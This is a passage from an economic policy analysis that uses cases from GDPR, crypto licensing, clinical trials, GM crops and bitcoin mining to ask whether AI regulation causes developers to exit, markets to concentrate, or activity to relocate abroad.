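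Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), believe that this is mostly what happened. In *Response*, they argue that the study by Janßen and colleagues lacks a control group and omits Google's own removals, and so probably overestimates the law's effect on exits. Their main evidence is the timing. Daily counts show that Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before GDPR applied. It lost another half million by the end of April, and then the number held steady for several weeks. A further 750,000 disappeared between May 19 and October. Janßen and colleagues collected data once a quarter, so their figures combine April's losses with those that followed the law.

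The number of apps fell by more than 100,000 in one day, which looks like the action of a store operator rather than decisions by thousands of developers. GDPR is a poor explanation for the roughly 45% of the decline that, by these counts, came before the pause. It is a much better explanation for the later losses, which began six days before the law took effect.

Kollnig and Binns are less convincing about Google's role, because the policy they cite took effect too late to explain removals in March or April 2018. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, but the requirement applied to new apps only from August 2018 and to updates from November. Google was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules, which fits the early losses better. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that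 didn't (29.7% against 15.6%). Janßen and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of GDPR's influence, but Google's privacy removals could also explain it.

Apple's store is the best available check on the claim that GDPR alone eliminated a third of apps. Kollnig and Binns report that the store's total number of apps barely changed in the first half of 2018, and that it lost about a tenth of its apps in the period after the law, about the same as in the period before. This counts against the claim, but new launches fell by about half on Apple's store too, and a change at Google could not have caused that directly.

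App launches began to fall on both stores before GDPR took effect in May 2018. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers preparing for the law, but their data from online forums show that developers hardly discussed it until early that year. The law probably reduced launches, but by less than 47%. The evidence does not support the claim that it drove out a third of all apps, and the apps it did drive out had few users.

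The study is also a poor guide to how many AI developers would exit, because GDPR has no size threshold comparable to those in the AI laws. Of the surveyed developers, 39% made apps as a hobby, and fewer than half earned anything from them. The compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York exempt almost all such developers. However, low usage is less reassuring for models than for apps, since a capable model with very few users is still dangerous if one of them is malicious.

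### New York's BitLicense

In June 2015, New York began requiring cryptocurrency businesses to get a license, soon nicknamed the BitLicense. The state acted after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost an estimated $560 million of its customers' bitcoins, according to Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016). The New York State Department of Financial Services' regulation, *Part 200. Virtual Currencies*, covers business "involving New York or a New York Resident", so it is a market-based rule, like the EU's AI Act.

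The license comes with far heavier duties than the AI laws impose. A licensee must:

- hold as much capital as the regulator considers sufficient, plus a bond or trust account to protect customers;
- verify customers' identities and report certain transactions above $10,000 within 24 hours;
- run a cybersecurity program and submit quarterly accounts and an annual audit;
- let the regulator inspect the business at least every two years;
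- get written approval before offering a materially new product.

Applicants also had to supply fingerprints and background reports and pay a $5,000 fee. The fee was a small part of the cost. Coinsetter's chief executive told Roberts that the company had spent nearly $50,000 on its application, and Bitstamp's chief legal officer said Bitstamp's application cost about $100,000.

Press reports described the result as an exodus. WAMC's *New York State BitLicense Triggers Exodus Of Startups* reported more than a dozen departures and applications of about 5,000 pages, whereas lawyers told Reuters that an application could run to 500. Roberts named ten companies that withdrew around the August deadline. ShapeShift, which had left in June, and Unbank, which shut down its bitcoin ATMs in the state, bring the total to 12. Another 22 companies had applied by the deadline, so about a third of these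 34 companies chose to leave.

Roberts wrote that some companies with offices in New York brought in moving trucks, but did not say which. Several of the best-known departures were by companies based elsewhere that stopped serving New York, such as Kraken and Hong Kong's Bitfinex. Unbank's closure removed machines from New York, but that isn't relocation either unless the machines went back into service in another state.

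Most of the best-funded companies stayed, but Kraken and Bitfinex left. Kraken did not offer US dollar trading to American residents at the time, so it had little New York business to protect, which helps explain its exit. ShapeShift let people exchange currencies without opening an account, and it objected that the license would have required it to collect their personal details. Roberts (2015), in *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*, quotes founder Erik Voorhees calling this data collection "unethical and dangerous". A cheaper application would not have kept ShapeShift in New York, because collecting personal details conflicted with the product. A requirement that developers be able to shut down every copy of a model would put open-weight developers in the same position.

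### Years of waiting for a license

For companies that applied, the wait became a bigger problem than the fee. The regulation set a 90-day deadline for deciding on a complete application but let the regulator extend it. The official who had designed the rule left just after it took effect, and some of the staff who understood it left soon after. Genesis Global Trading applied in August 2015 and waited until May 2018. New York had approved five companies in three years, while Japan, which began licensing exchanges in April 2017, had approved 16 by the start of 2018 (Wieczner, 2018, *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck*).

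One applicant, the bitcoin ATM operator Coinsource, considered each of New York's demands reasonable, but its general counsel said "it can't be a three-year process." Another, BitPay, had to redo its paperwork because a financial quarter ended while it waited.

Most companies already operating in New York could continue while the regulator considered their applications, but newcomers had to stay out. In late 2018, the trading app Robinhood was offering cryptocurrency in other states but still waiting for approval in New York. Hackett, Roberts and Wieczner (2018), in *The Ledger*, obtained the regulator's figures through a public records request and found that only ten more companies had applied since mid-2016, although the industry had grown enormously.

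Later counts come from CoinDesk's *Mga Tatanggap ng BitLicense* (2020), a list of approved companies, and The Block's *Mastercard secures New York State BitLicense* (2026):

| Date | Applications so far | Licenses granted so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 22 | 0 | Roberts |
| June 2016 | 26 | 2 | Wieczner |
| November 2018 | 36 | 10 | Hackett and colleagues |
| June 2020 | not given | 19 | CoinDesk |
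| May 2026 | not given | about 40 | The Block |

The 2020 figure excludes six trust companies, which operate under a different kind of approval. The law firm Carlton Fields counted all 25 approvals as BitLicenses, so its count makes the regulator look somewhat faster than it was.

Some companies left because the regulator ordered them to. Bittrex applied for a New York virtual currency license in 2015 and served customers there until 2019, when the regulator refused the license and ordered it to stop. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *New York denies Bittrex a virtual currency license* (2019), the regulator found that Bittrex had not shown it would run its business honestly and carefully. If that judgment was right, the rule worked as intended, and a count of departures that includes such cases overstates the harm.

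New York has since made it easier to enter the market. The 2015 regulation already allowed conditional licenses, and in 2020 the state proposed letting newcomers get one by working with a licensed partner. Hunton's *New York announces five BitLicense initiatives* describes this proposal and new guidance that let licensees self-certify some of the currencies they list. Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) gives PayPal's entry through a partnership with the licensed company Paxos as the standard example. Since 2023, however, licensees have had to pay for their own supervision, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) explains.

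The number of full licenses grew by about six a year between late 2018 and mid-2020, then by three or four a year. The reforms therefore did not speed up full licensing for long, although the count may leave out companies that entered through a partner.

Under the BitLicense rules, developing and distributing software does not by itself require a license, so a programmer in New York could publish the code for a cryptocurrency wallet without one. Publishing model weights is much closer to publishing wallet code than to running an exchange. The response to the BitLicense by companies with paying customers is therefore little evidence of how people who give files away would respond to licensing.

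### Clinical trials in Europe

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001, which member states had to apply from May 2004, regulated the testing of medicines on people. A sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, needed approval from the national regulator and an ethics committee in every country where it ran the trial. Unlike GDPR and the BitLicense, the directive was a production-based rule. A drug maker could test a medicine in the United States and still sell it in Europe, so it could move a trial without giving up the European market.

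Clinical trial applications fell substantially. O'Donnell's *A Race to the Finish for CTs in Europe* (2012) reports figures that a European Commission official gave at a meeting in early December 2011: 5,028 applications in 2007, 4,629 in 2008 and 3,490 in 2011. The last figure probably did not cover the full year. BioCentury's *EC proposes to simplify clinical trial authorizations* reports the Commission's later figure for 2011 of about 3,800, roughly 25% below 2007. The Commission cited that decline when it proposed to replace the directive.

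The average delay before a trial could start rose by 90% to 152 days, which implies about 80 days before the directive. Much of the burden came from sponsors having to send the same information to each country. Only 24% of trials took place in more than one country and so faced this duplication, but they involved about 67% of all participants. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012), the Commission also credited the directive with important improvements in the safety of trials and the reliability of their data. The same directive may have caused some or all of the decline in applications.

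Universities and hospitals that run trials without a commercial sponsor were among the directive's most vocal critics. The European Commission estimated that their administrative costs had risen by 98%, while drug companies needed about twice as many staff to handle approvals. Universities cannot recover such costs from sales, so one would expect them to have stopped running trials first.

Figures from the Danish Health and Medicines Authority suggest the opposite. Between 2007 and 2011, trials run by companies in Denmark fell from 207 to 154, about as steeply as applications across the EU. Trials run by researchers rose from 63 to 117, so the total hardly changed. Denmark is a small country, and its researchers ran unusually few trials in 2007, but the pattern also holds from 2005 to 2012, when researcher trials rose from 89 to 106 and company trials fell from 215 to 153. Companies can choose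 among countries when they plan a trial, whereas a hospital doctor in Copenhagen usually needs to work with patients there. Whether trials leave a country may therefore depend more on whether the people running them can go elsewhere than on whether they can pay to stay.

According to a summary by the European Parliament, the Commission held that the directive had contributed to the decline by making trials more expensive and harder to run, but did not blame it alone. The timing supports this caution, since the decline that the Commission measured began three years after countries had to apply the directive. The 2008 financial crisis and the lower cost of trials in Asia are plausible additional causes. Applications also fall by the same amount whether a sponsor cancels a trial or moves it elsewhere. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) treats changes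 in applications as a measure of a country's attractiveness for research, but they also depend on how many new drugs companies have to test.

The EU adopted the replacement in 2014. It lets a sponsor submit one application for all countries and puts one country in charge of the main review. BioCentury expected it to take effect in 2016, but delays in building the shared online portal held it back until January 2022. Sponsors therefore worked under the old directive for almost ten years after the Commission publicly acknowledged its faults.

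The reform has not clearly brought trials back. By the drug industry's count, Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023. These figures can't show whether the reform failed, because most of that period came before it took effect, and a region's share also falls when trials elsewhere grow faster, as they did in China. But the figures do suggest that simplifying a rule years later may not undo the decline.

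### Which rules make developers leave, and who goes first

All three cases fit a simple calculation. Suppose a developer would earn V a year in the regulated market from a product that lasts T years. Complying costs a fixed amount F, approval takes d years, and the chance of getting it is p. A developer who cares only about money stays if

p × V × (T − d) > F

Suppose a company could earn $50,000 a year in New York for five years, but its application would cost $100,000. If approval were immediate and certain, the company would earn $250,000 and should apply. If it had to wait three years for a two-in-three chance of approval, only two years of earnings would remain, so it could expect about $67,000 and should not apply. The two-in-three chance matches New York's record up to November 2018, when the regulator had approved 10 of the 15 applications it had decided. The other figures are illustrative.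 The application costs the same in both cases, so delay and uncertainty alone change the decision.

A fixed cost alone drives out products that earn very little, as happened on Google Play. Delay matters most for newcomers and short-lived products. A three-year wait would outlast the commercial life of most AI models, so a licensing system as slow as New York's would effectively ban new entrants. Uncertainty can lead a developer to drop even a lawful product, as the German developer did with several small apps. A duty that conflicts with a product's design, like the one ShapeShift faced, can drive a company out regardless of its finances.

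By this calculation, the AI laws now in force in Europe and California would cause few exits, and New York's should be similar. None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval, so d is zero and p is effectively one. The compute thresholds also exempt the hobbyists and small companies that would otherwise leave first. The remaining fixed cost is small for a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars in the market.

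The fixed cost of complying may outweigh the value of staying in the market for a developer who gives a model away and earns little in the regulated place, much as Kraken had little New York business to lose. The developer most likely to withdraw is therefore a foreign laboratory that has trained a model above the EU's threshold but has few European customers. The EU's power to request a recall adds to the pressure. But the laboratory can stop offering the model to Europeans without closing, moving or taking the file off the internet.

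## Concentration: whether rules favour large incumbents

When some developers leave a market, the remaining ones take over their customers. If mostly small developers leave, the market becomes more concentrated, with a few firms holding more of it. Critics of regulation count this as a harm in itself. It also matters for the relocation argument, because customers who switch to a large domestic company have not switched to a foreign one.

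### How to measure concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. With shares in percent, it runs from near 0, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Take an invented market with four firms, the smallest of which (D) leaves:

| Firm | Before | After, if D's customers spread in proportion | After, if they all join A |
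|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44.4% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 33.3% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 22.2% | 20% |
| D | 10% | none | none |
| HHI | 3,000 | 3,580 | 3,800 |

Either change is large by the standards of American merger regulators, who look closely at a rise of about 100 points. Since 2023 they have called a market above 1,800 points highly concentrated; before that, the threshold was 2,500.

If firms with a combined market share s leave, and their customers move to the remaining firms in proportion to those firms' shares, the HHI rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s)². The apps that left Google Play around the start of GDPR were a third of all apps but had only 3.3% of usage, so losing them could have raised the index by no more than 7%. The index also stays the same if every firm shrinks by the same percentage. A rule can therefore badly harm small producers or greatly shrink the market with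 little or no change in the index.

### Why a fixed cost favors large firms

Suppose a safety duty costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 40% of the budget of a developer that spends $5 million, but 0.2% of the budget of one that spends $1 billion. The small developer would have to cut much of its other work to comply, while the large one could easily absorb the cost.

Smaller companies are at a disadvantage because the cost is fixed. A levy of 1% of revenue would burden large and small companies equally. Real duties fall between these two cases. A company writes one safety framework however many models it has, but must test each model separately. Neither cost grows much with the number of users, so a company with more users pays less per user.

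### Website vendors after GDPR

Most websites rely on outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors handle visitors' personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied which vendors websites kept when GDPR took effect in May 2018. The sample drew on the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, leaving 27,303 usable sites after overlaps and failures. A program opened each homepage through a French internet connection and recorded every vendor the page contacted, once just before the law took effect and 13 more times by the end of the year.

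Within a week, the average site's number of vendors fell by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration, measured by the HHI, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google's combined share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%. Google and Facebook also lost customers, but fewer than other vendors did. The share of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45%.

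By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall HHI had returned to about their levels before the law. But advertising, which regulators had criticized most, still had 6% fewer vendors per site and a 6% higher HHI than before the law.

It's hard to know why the effect faded. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have decided that they had overreacted. But vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before GDPR, and Johnson and colleagues had no group of unaffected sites for comparison. The initial drop is firmer evidence of the law's effect, since three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline.

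Small vendors lost customers within a week rather than going bankrupt, so a fixed cost does not explain that drop well. An older theory held that privacy rules favour well-known companies because people more readily give them consent. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites that used a consent tool with sites that didn't, and the HHI rose by 25 points in both groups. The websites, rather than their visitors, seem to have preferred large vendors, perhaps because these offered a better product or looked legally safer.

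Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, also found that Google gained, but by much less. They followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after it. The HHI rose by 16 points (1.7%) from 951, and Google's overall share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but fell by 1.1 in video and 0.4 in the services that deliver website content and code. Excluding Google, the HHI showed no clear change.

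The starting values differ because Peukert and colleagues add all of Google's services together, whereas Johnson and colleagues count them separately. This does not explain the gap in the results, because squaring Google's combined share in Johnson and colleagues' data still gives a rise of 23%, from 829 before the law to 1,018 a week after it. A likelier reason is that Peukert and colleagues used data from a program that viewed websites from California, where many sites had no legal duty to change anything. They also fitted a straight line to the six months after the law, which would smooth out a brief spike.

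Research on mobile apps points partly the other way. Wu and Pang (2021), in *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with that in a comparison group. They found that the rankings of top free apps became more volatile after GDPR, which they interpret as stronger competition, while those of paid apps became more stable. Their explanation is that a privacy law makes entry more expensive but also reduces the advantage established companies get from the data they have collected. Free apps usually depend on advertising, where such data matters most, so the second effect may have been larger for them.

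This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. But rankings don't measure concentration, because they can reshuffle among a few large publishers while fewer newcomers arrive. The mechanism also applies poorly to AI, because a safety duty takes little away from a leading laboratory, except that newcomers may learn how to test a model from its published documents.

Regulation may also help lesser-known suppliers by making customers trust them more. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* describes research that found foreign apps did better in the EU after GDPR, mainly because the law reassured users. The same research found that GDPR made it harder for smaller firms to enter or stay in the market.

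### Crypto licenses in the EU

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is a harder test, because companies that don't get a license have to stop operating. It replaced national registrations, and companies already in business had until July 1, 2026, at the latest to get authorization. *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers* (Lambert, 2026) cites figures from the data company Kaiko showing that only about 210 of more than 1,200 previously registered companies (less than 18%) had done so by late June. Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026) gave a similar proportion for May.

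*Thousands of crypto firms miss EU license deadline* (Hodge, 2026) puts the number of firms that failed in the thousands, which is impossible if Kaiko's count is right. The two counts probably measure different things, since a national registration could be a formality and some registered companies may never have done much business.

These figures overstate how many competitors Europe lost. Under the old system, companies operating in several countries often registered a subsidiary in each, whereas one MiCA license covers the whole EU. The number of authorized companies would therefore have fallen even if every business had continued. Some companies also had little chance of meeting the deadline, because ten EU jurisdictions had not issued any licenses by late June.

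Being large did not guarantee authorization. A week before the deadline, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), warned that some "significant providers" might still lack it. ESMA told unauthorized companies to stop taking new customers at once and wind down their EU business. Their customers could move their assets to an authorized company, which would make the licensed market more concentrated, or leave that market for a wallet that they control themselves, using software that no company supervises. Companies outside the EU could not lawfully take over the business, because MiCA bars them from serving EU customers unless the customer approaches them entirely unprompted.

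Mergers may add to the concentration. PYMNTS's *EU's New MiCA Rules Could Mean More Crypto Mergers* (2026) reports that the rules are expected to change who owns companies in the sector. There are not yet any market shares from before and after the deadline to calculate an HHI from. If the roughly 1,000 companies without a license held 5% of the market between them, losing them would raise the index by at most 11%. If they held 30%, it could double.

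### Whether crypto rules served companies or consumers

Incumbents may also ask for rules that keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulated industries in effect buy their regulation from the government, at the expense of consumers, who are too scattered to organize. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested this theory on crypto in *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024). They recorded which of 15 kinds of crypto rule each American state had in force each month from 2010 to 2022. They then compared the number of rules in force with consumer complaints and the industry's lobbying spending.

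Consumer complaints and industry lobbying were both associated with more regulation, so neither alone accounts for the rules. One more complaint per million residents in a month corresponded to about 25% more rules the next month. The effect of lobbying was four times as large in states with a big financial sector.

More regulation also went with more investment, contrary to what the exit stories would suggest. In the financial states, a typical increase in regulation (one standard deviation) came with about 30% more capital for crypto companies, while other states showed no clear effect. To study New York's BitLicense, Aquilina and colleagues compared companies based in New York with similar ones elsewhere. Two years after the rule, the New York companies had raised about 1.4 times as much as the others. Young companies and start-ups benefited in particular, and much of the new money came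 from foreign or inexperienced investors. The researchers conclude that the license made it easier for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

However, about 80% of the companies in the New York comparison made software, which did not require a license. Many of those that raised more money may therefore have benefited from New York's reputation for strict oversight without needing a license themselves. The comparison also doesn't count companies based elsewhere that stopped serving New York, such as Kraken, as losses.

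The study is a limited test of whether incumbents capture regulation. It covers crypto because the industry was new and had no incumbents, so the companies that lobbied were mostly newcomers who wanted legitimacy and funding. AI already has large, established developers with much more to protect. The finding that lobbying influenced the rules is more relevant to them than the finding that newcomers benefited.

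### Approval costs for genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are the usual example of an industry that became concentrated in a few large companies because of regulation. Before a company sells seed with a new trait, such as resistance to an insect, it has to satisfy regulators in the countries that will grow the crop and those that will import it. The agricultural economists Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford estimated in 2007 that compliance cost roughly $6 million to $15 million for a new type of GM corn. In a 2011 survey of six large companies by the consultancy Phillips McDougall, the figure was about $35 million, out of $136 million to discover, develop and register a new trait. The survey was commissioned by CropLife International, a trade group whose members had an interest in a high figure.

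Even by the industry's count, about three-quarters of the cost was research and development. A university or a small seed company would have struggled to pay for that even with no regulation, though an extra $35 million in regulatory costs could still rule out a crop with a small market.

The seed industry is concentrated. According to the US Department of Agriculture, Bayer and Corteva together had about 72% of the American corn seed market and 66% of the soybean seed market in 2018–2020. Mergers contributed directly to this. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, and Corteva came out of the 2017 merger of Dow and DuPont. When two firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, so a merger between firms with 20% and 15% adds 600 points. Some of the concentration is older than GM crops. Pioneer, now part of Corteva, already sold about two-fifths of America's corn seed when the first GM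 corn reached farmers in the mid-1990s.

The effect of patents is harder to separate from that of regulation, because both apply to the same products. Monsanto's patent on its first herbicide-resistant soybean expired in 2015, and the University of Arkansas released a cheap variety with the same trait, which farmers could save and replant. The university did not need to repeat the safety studies, because regulators had already approved the trait and Monsanto had agreed to maintain the foreign approvals for several years. The patent had been the barrier for that product, but a newcomer with its own trait would still have had to pay for approval.

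Argentina provides some evidence that approval costs matter too. In 2015 it began to exempt gene-edited crops from its GM rules if they contain no foreign DNA. Whelan, Gutti and Lema, who worked on the policy, found in 2020 that small companies and public research institutes had submitted most of the exempted products, whereas multinationals dominated GM approvals. Gene editing is also a cheaper technique, which would have attracted smaller developers anyway, so the exemption explains only part of the difference.

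### What this means for open models

The compute thresholds in the AI laws exempt the smallest developers from this burden, since a laboratory with a $5 million budget cannot afford a training run large enough to cross them. A run at the EU's threshold costs about $17 million by the earlier estimate, so a $2 million duty would add 12% to its cost.

Few companies can pay for such training runs anyway. The price of computing keeps out far more competitors than the paperwork does, as research costs do for new crop traits. If an AI market would have five serious developers with or without a rule, the rule did not cause the concentration.

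This protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a run at the EU's threshold would cost about $4 million after four years, and complying with the same $2 million duty would add nearly half to that cost. Smaller laboratories, and perhaps universities, would then face the burden that the threshold was meant to spare them, though the Commission can raise the threshold. Cheaper computing would affect California's heavier duties less, because they depend on revenue as well as computing.

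A threshold also does not address customers' caution, which caused most of the shift after GDPR. A European company that builds a product on an open model needs documentation from the model's developer, and its lawyers may prefer a well-known developer. A release that excludes the EU is even less attractive, because the provider's duties then pass to the company using the model. Small developers could therefore lose business customers even when the law exempts them.

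Under GDPR, websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as websites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the law bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue, so a company with little European business risks almost as large a fine as one with a lot. The AI Act also bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue, which gives a large foreign laboratory with few European customers one more reason to withdraw from Europe.

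For open models, the number of developers matters less to concentration than whether they keep publishing their weights. Anyone can run an open model and sell access to it, so one developer's model can support many competing businesses. Suppose six hosting companies each serve 5% of a market with the same open model. Together they add 150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration. If the developer closes the weights and serves all those customers itself, its 30% share adds 900 points. A rule that led one popular developer to close its weights could therefore raise concentration more than the exit of a dozen small laboratories.

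### Whether concentration makes AI safer

A regulator with limited staff can supervise five companies more closely than five hundred. In a survey published in 2020, 21 of 30 European data protection authorities said they lacked the people, money or technical means to do their work. France's regulator issued its first fines over websites' use of cookies to Google (€100 million) and Amazon (€35 million). A few developers could also agree on common precautions more easily than many could. In a 2016 model of a race to build powerful AI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional competitors can increase the danger, because each has more reason to skimp on safety.

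But a dominant company can ignore what the rest of its industry agrees on. In 2018, Google and Facebook stayed out of the advertising industry's shared system for passing on users' privacy choices. This made their services more work for websites to use, but most websites kept them. In AI, a developer whose customers have no alternative loses little by testing carelessly, at least until something goes wrong. A flaw in its model would also affect many more people at once than a flaw in a smaller developer's model would.

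A few large companies can also lobby more effectively than many small ones, because each large company gains enough from a favourable rule to cover the cost of lobbying. The link between lobbying and crypto rules makes this a realistic concern for AI. It is a weaker argument against filing duties than against licensing, because a company can't use a duty to publish documents to keep a competitor off the market. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, so they evidently did not expect it to benefit them on balance.

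How much concentration reduces outside scrutiny depends on whether the remaining models are open. Independent researchers can examine an open model without permission, but they can examine a closed one only as far as the company allows. A rule requiring companies to admit outside evaluators can make up for only part of that difference. Five developers of open models would therefore allow more outside scrutiny than twenty developers of closed ones.

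Having fewer companies to supervise also helps a regulator less with open models than with closed ones. A single capable open model without adequate safeguards can give a dangerous tool to anyone who downloads it, and the number of other open developers makes little difference. A more concentrated market helps the regulator only if the remaining developers are more careful than those that left, and if it can regulate them.

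## Relocation: when the work itself moves

Critics who say regulation drives AI development abroad usually mean relocation, in which a developer stays in business but moves its work, its staff or its legal home. Relocation could be worse for safety than exit, because the risky work continues and the regulator may no longer be able to supervise it.

### What can move

The following things can move, and often only one of them does:

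- Legal registration. A company incorporates in another country, which can take a few weeks and cost a few thousand dollars. Its employees may not notice.
- Staff. Researchers or whole teams change countries, which means visas, new homes and new schools, and some of them will refuse.
- Physical production. Machines, factories or laboratory procedures start up in another place.
- New projects. The company leaves everything where it is but starts its next product elsewhere.

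Registrations are the easiest of these to count, but they are the weakest evidence about safety. A company that registers in Malta while its programmers stay in San Francisco works as carefully as before, though it may answer to a different regulator. New projects are the hardest to count because nobody visibly leaves. Drug companies ran fewer trials in Europe after 2007, but there were no conspicuous site closures. The companies may have planned their next trials in another country.

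### How to tell moved activity from growth

To measure leakage, a researcher has to estimate how much activity each place would have had without the rule:

leakage = (gain elsewhere beyond what would have happened anyway) ÷ (loss in the regulated place compared with what would have happened anyway)

Nobody can observe what would have happened anyway, so researchers use other places as a guide. A typical study estimates an equation like this one:

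Y(r,t) = α(r) + γ(t) + β × D(r,t) + ε

Y is the amount of activity in region r in month t. α(r) accounts for lasting differences between regions, and γ(t) accounts for whatever affects all regions in the same month, such as a worldwide boom. Economists call these terms fixed effects. D equals one in the suspected destination after the rule and zero otherwise, so β measures how much more the destination grew than the other regions.

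Researchers commonly check the result with an event study and a placebo test. In the event study, they estimate β separately for each month. If the destination was already pulling ahead before the rule, the rule did not start that trend. In the placebo test, they pretend the rule affected another region or began on another date. A large "effect" there suggests that the method is picking up noise.

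Both checks help establish that the destination grew unusually fast from a certain date, but passing them does not alone demonstrate relocation. To show that the growth came from the regulated place, a researcher also needs to find a matching loss there or follow individual companies.

### Token offerings after the DAO Report

In an initial coin offering (ICO), a start-up raises money by selling newly created digital tokens online. In a July 2017 report, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the tokens sold by one such project, the DAO, were securities. Its reasoning would bring many other offerings under American securities law. Issuers could now expect the SEC to take action against them, although the report contained no new rule.

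Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, examined whether offerings then shifted to Europe. They counted monthly offerings in eight world regions from January 2014 to December 2021. Before the DAO Report, Europe averaged 2.6 offerings a month. Afterward, it had about 14 more a month than the comparison with other regions would predict. This gap first appeared right after July 2017. In the placebo test, the largest gap for any other region was 4.4 offerings a month, for Asia.

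The study's totals are enough to reproduce the estimate. European launches rose from 2.6 to 18.7 a month, an increase of 16.1. Launches in the average region outside Europe rose from 0.5 to 2.7, an increase of 2.2, so the difference between the two increases is 13.9.

This subtraction assumes that Europe would otherwise have gained the same number of offerings as regions that started with almost none. It is at least as reasonable to assume that Europe would have grown at the same rate. Offerings outside Europe grew 5.4-fold, and the same growth would have brought Europe to about 14 a month. The excess is then four or five offerings a month, about a third of the headline figure. Europe's share of the world's offerings rose from 43% to 50%, a noticeable increase but not a mass move from other regions. The researchers also report a larger proportional effect from a logarithmic model, but that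 model adds one to every count, which understates growth in regions that started near zero.

The study also offers no direct evidence that the report reduced American launches. In the placebo test, North America's estimate was slightly positive (1.3), which implies that its launches rose by about five a month after the report, though they might have risen more without it.

Sharma and colleagues advise against strong causal claims because they have only eight regions and other things happened in crypto markets at the same time. They also caution that their location data may reflect legal domicile more than where people worked, since they assigned each project to the country of its registered entity whenever they could. When they left out six popular jurisdictions (Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar), the estimate fell from 13.9 to 5.7, so much of the shift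 may have been only a change in where projects were registered.

Registering abroad was not always enough to avoid American law either, because the law covers sales to American investors. The messaging company Telegram was incorporated in the British Virgin Islands and run from Dubai when the SEC sued to stop its token sale in 2019. In 2020, it agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors.

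Another reason for caution is that China and South Korea banned ICOs in September 2017, two months after the DAO Report. *Ban, Boom, and Echo!* (Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, 2022) studied the effect of those bans on other countries, using quarterly data from 2015 to 2019. The number of offerings elsewhere jumped by 83% in the next quarter, but the amount of money raised did not jump. The number of offerings that expert reviewers rated poorly rose by 133%. Total offerings then fell by 21% a quarter, a pace that would cancel the jump within three quarters.

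Bellavitis and colleagues think the jump came mainly from entrepreneurs in other countries who expected their own governments to act next and hurried to sell tokens while they could. They give less weight to Chinese and Korean companies moving abroad. In the longer run the bans seem to have improved the market, because poorly rated offerings disappeared much faster than highly rated ones. However, their measure of the ban changes at the same time for every country, so it could also reflect the DAO Report or the crypto boom of late 2017, although they controlled for the price of bitcoin and for media coverage. Neither study can confidently separate the effect of the DAO Report from the effects of the Chinese and Korean bans.

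### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is a better test because it uses physical machines. Miners run specialized computers that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new bitcoins. A bitcoin is worth the same wherever someone mines it, so miners look for cheap electricity. China's ban was a purely production-based rule, so a miner who shipped the machines to Texas lost no customers.

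Chinese provinces began closing mines in spring 2021, and the national crackdown followed by June. The world's total mining power fell by 38% that month, according to Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*. The reported shares then changed as follows:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
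| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that total mining power had almost returned to its pre-ban level by the end of 2021. This looks like nearly complete leakage within six months.

Some of the shift would have happened anyway. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* reports that China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the national ban. Mining power in the United States grew by two-thirds between January and June 2021, mostly before any Chinese machines could have arrived.

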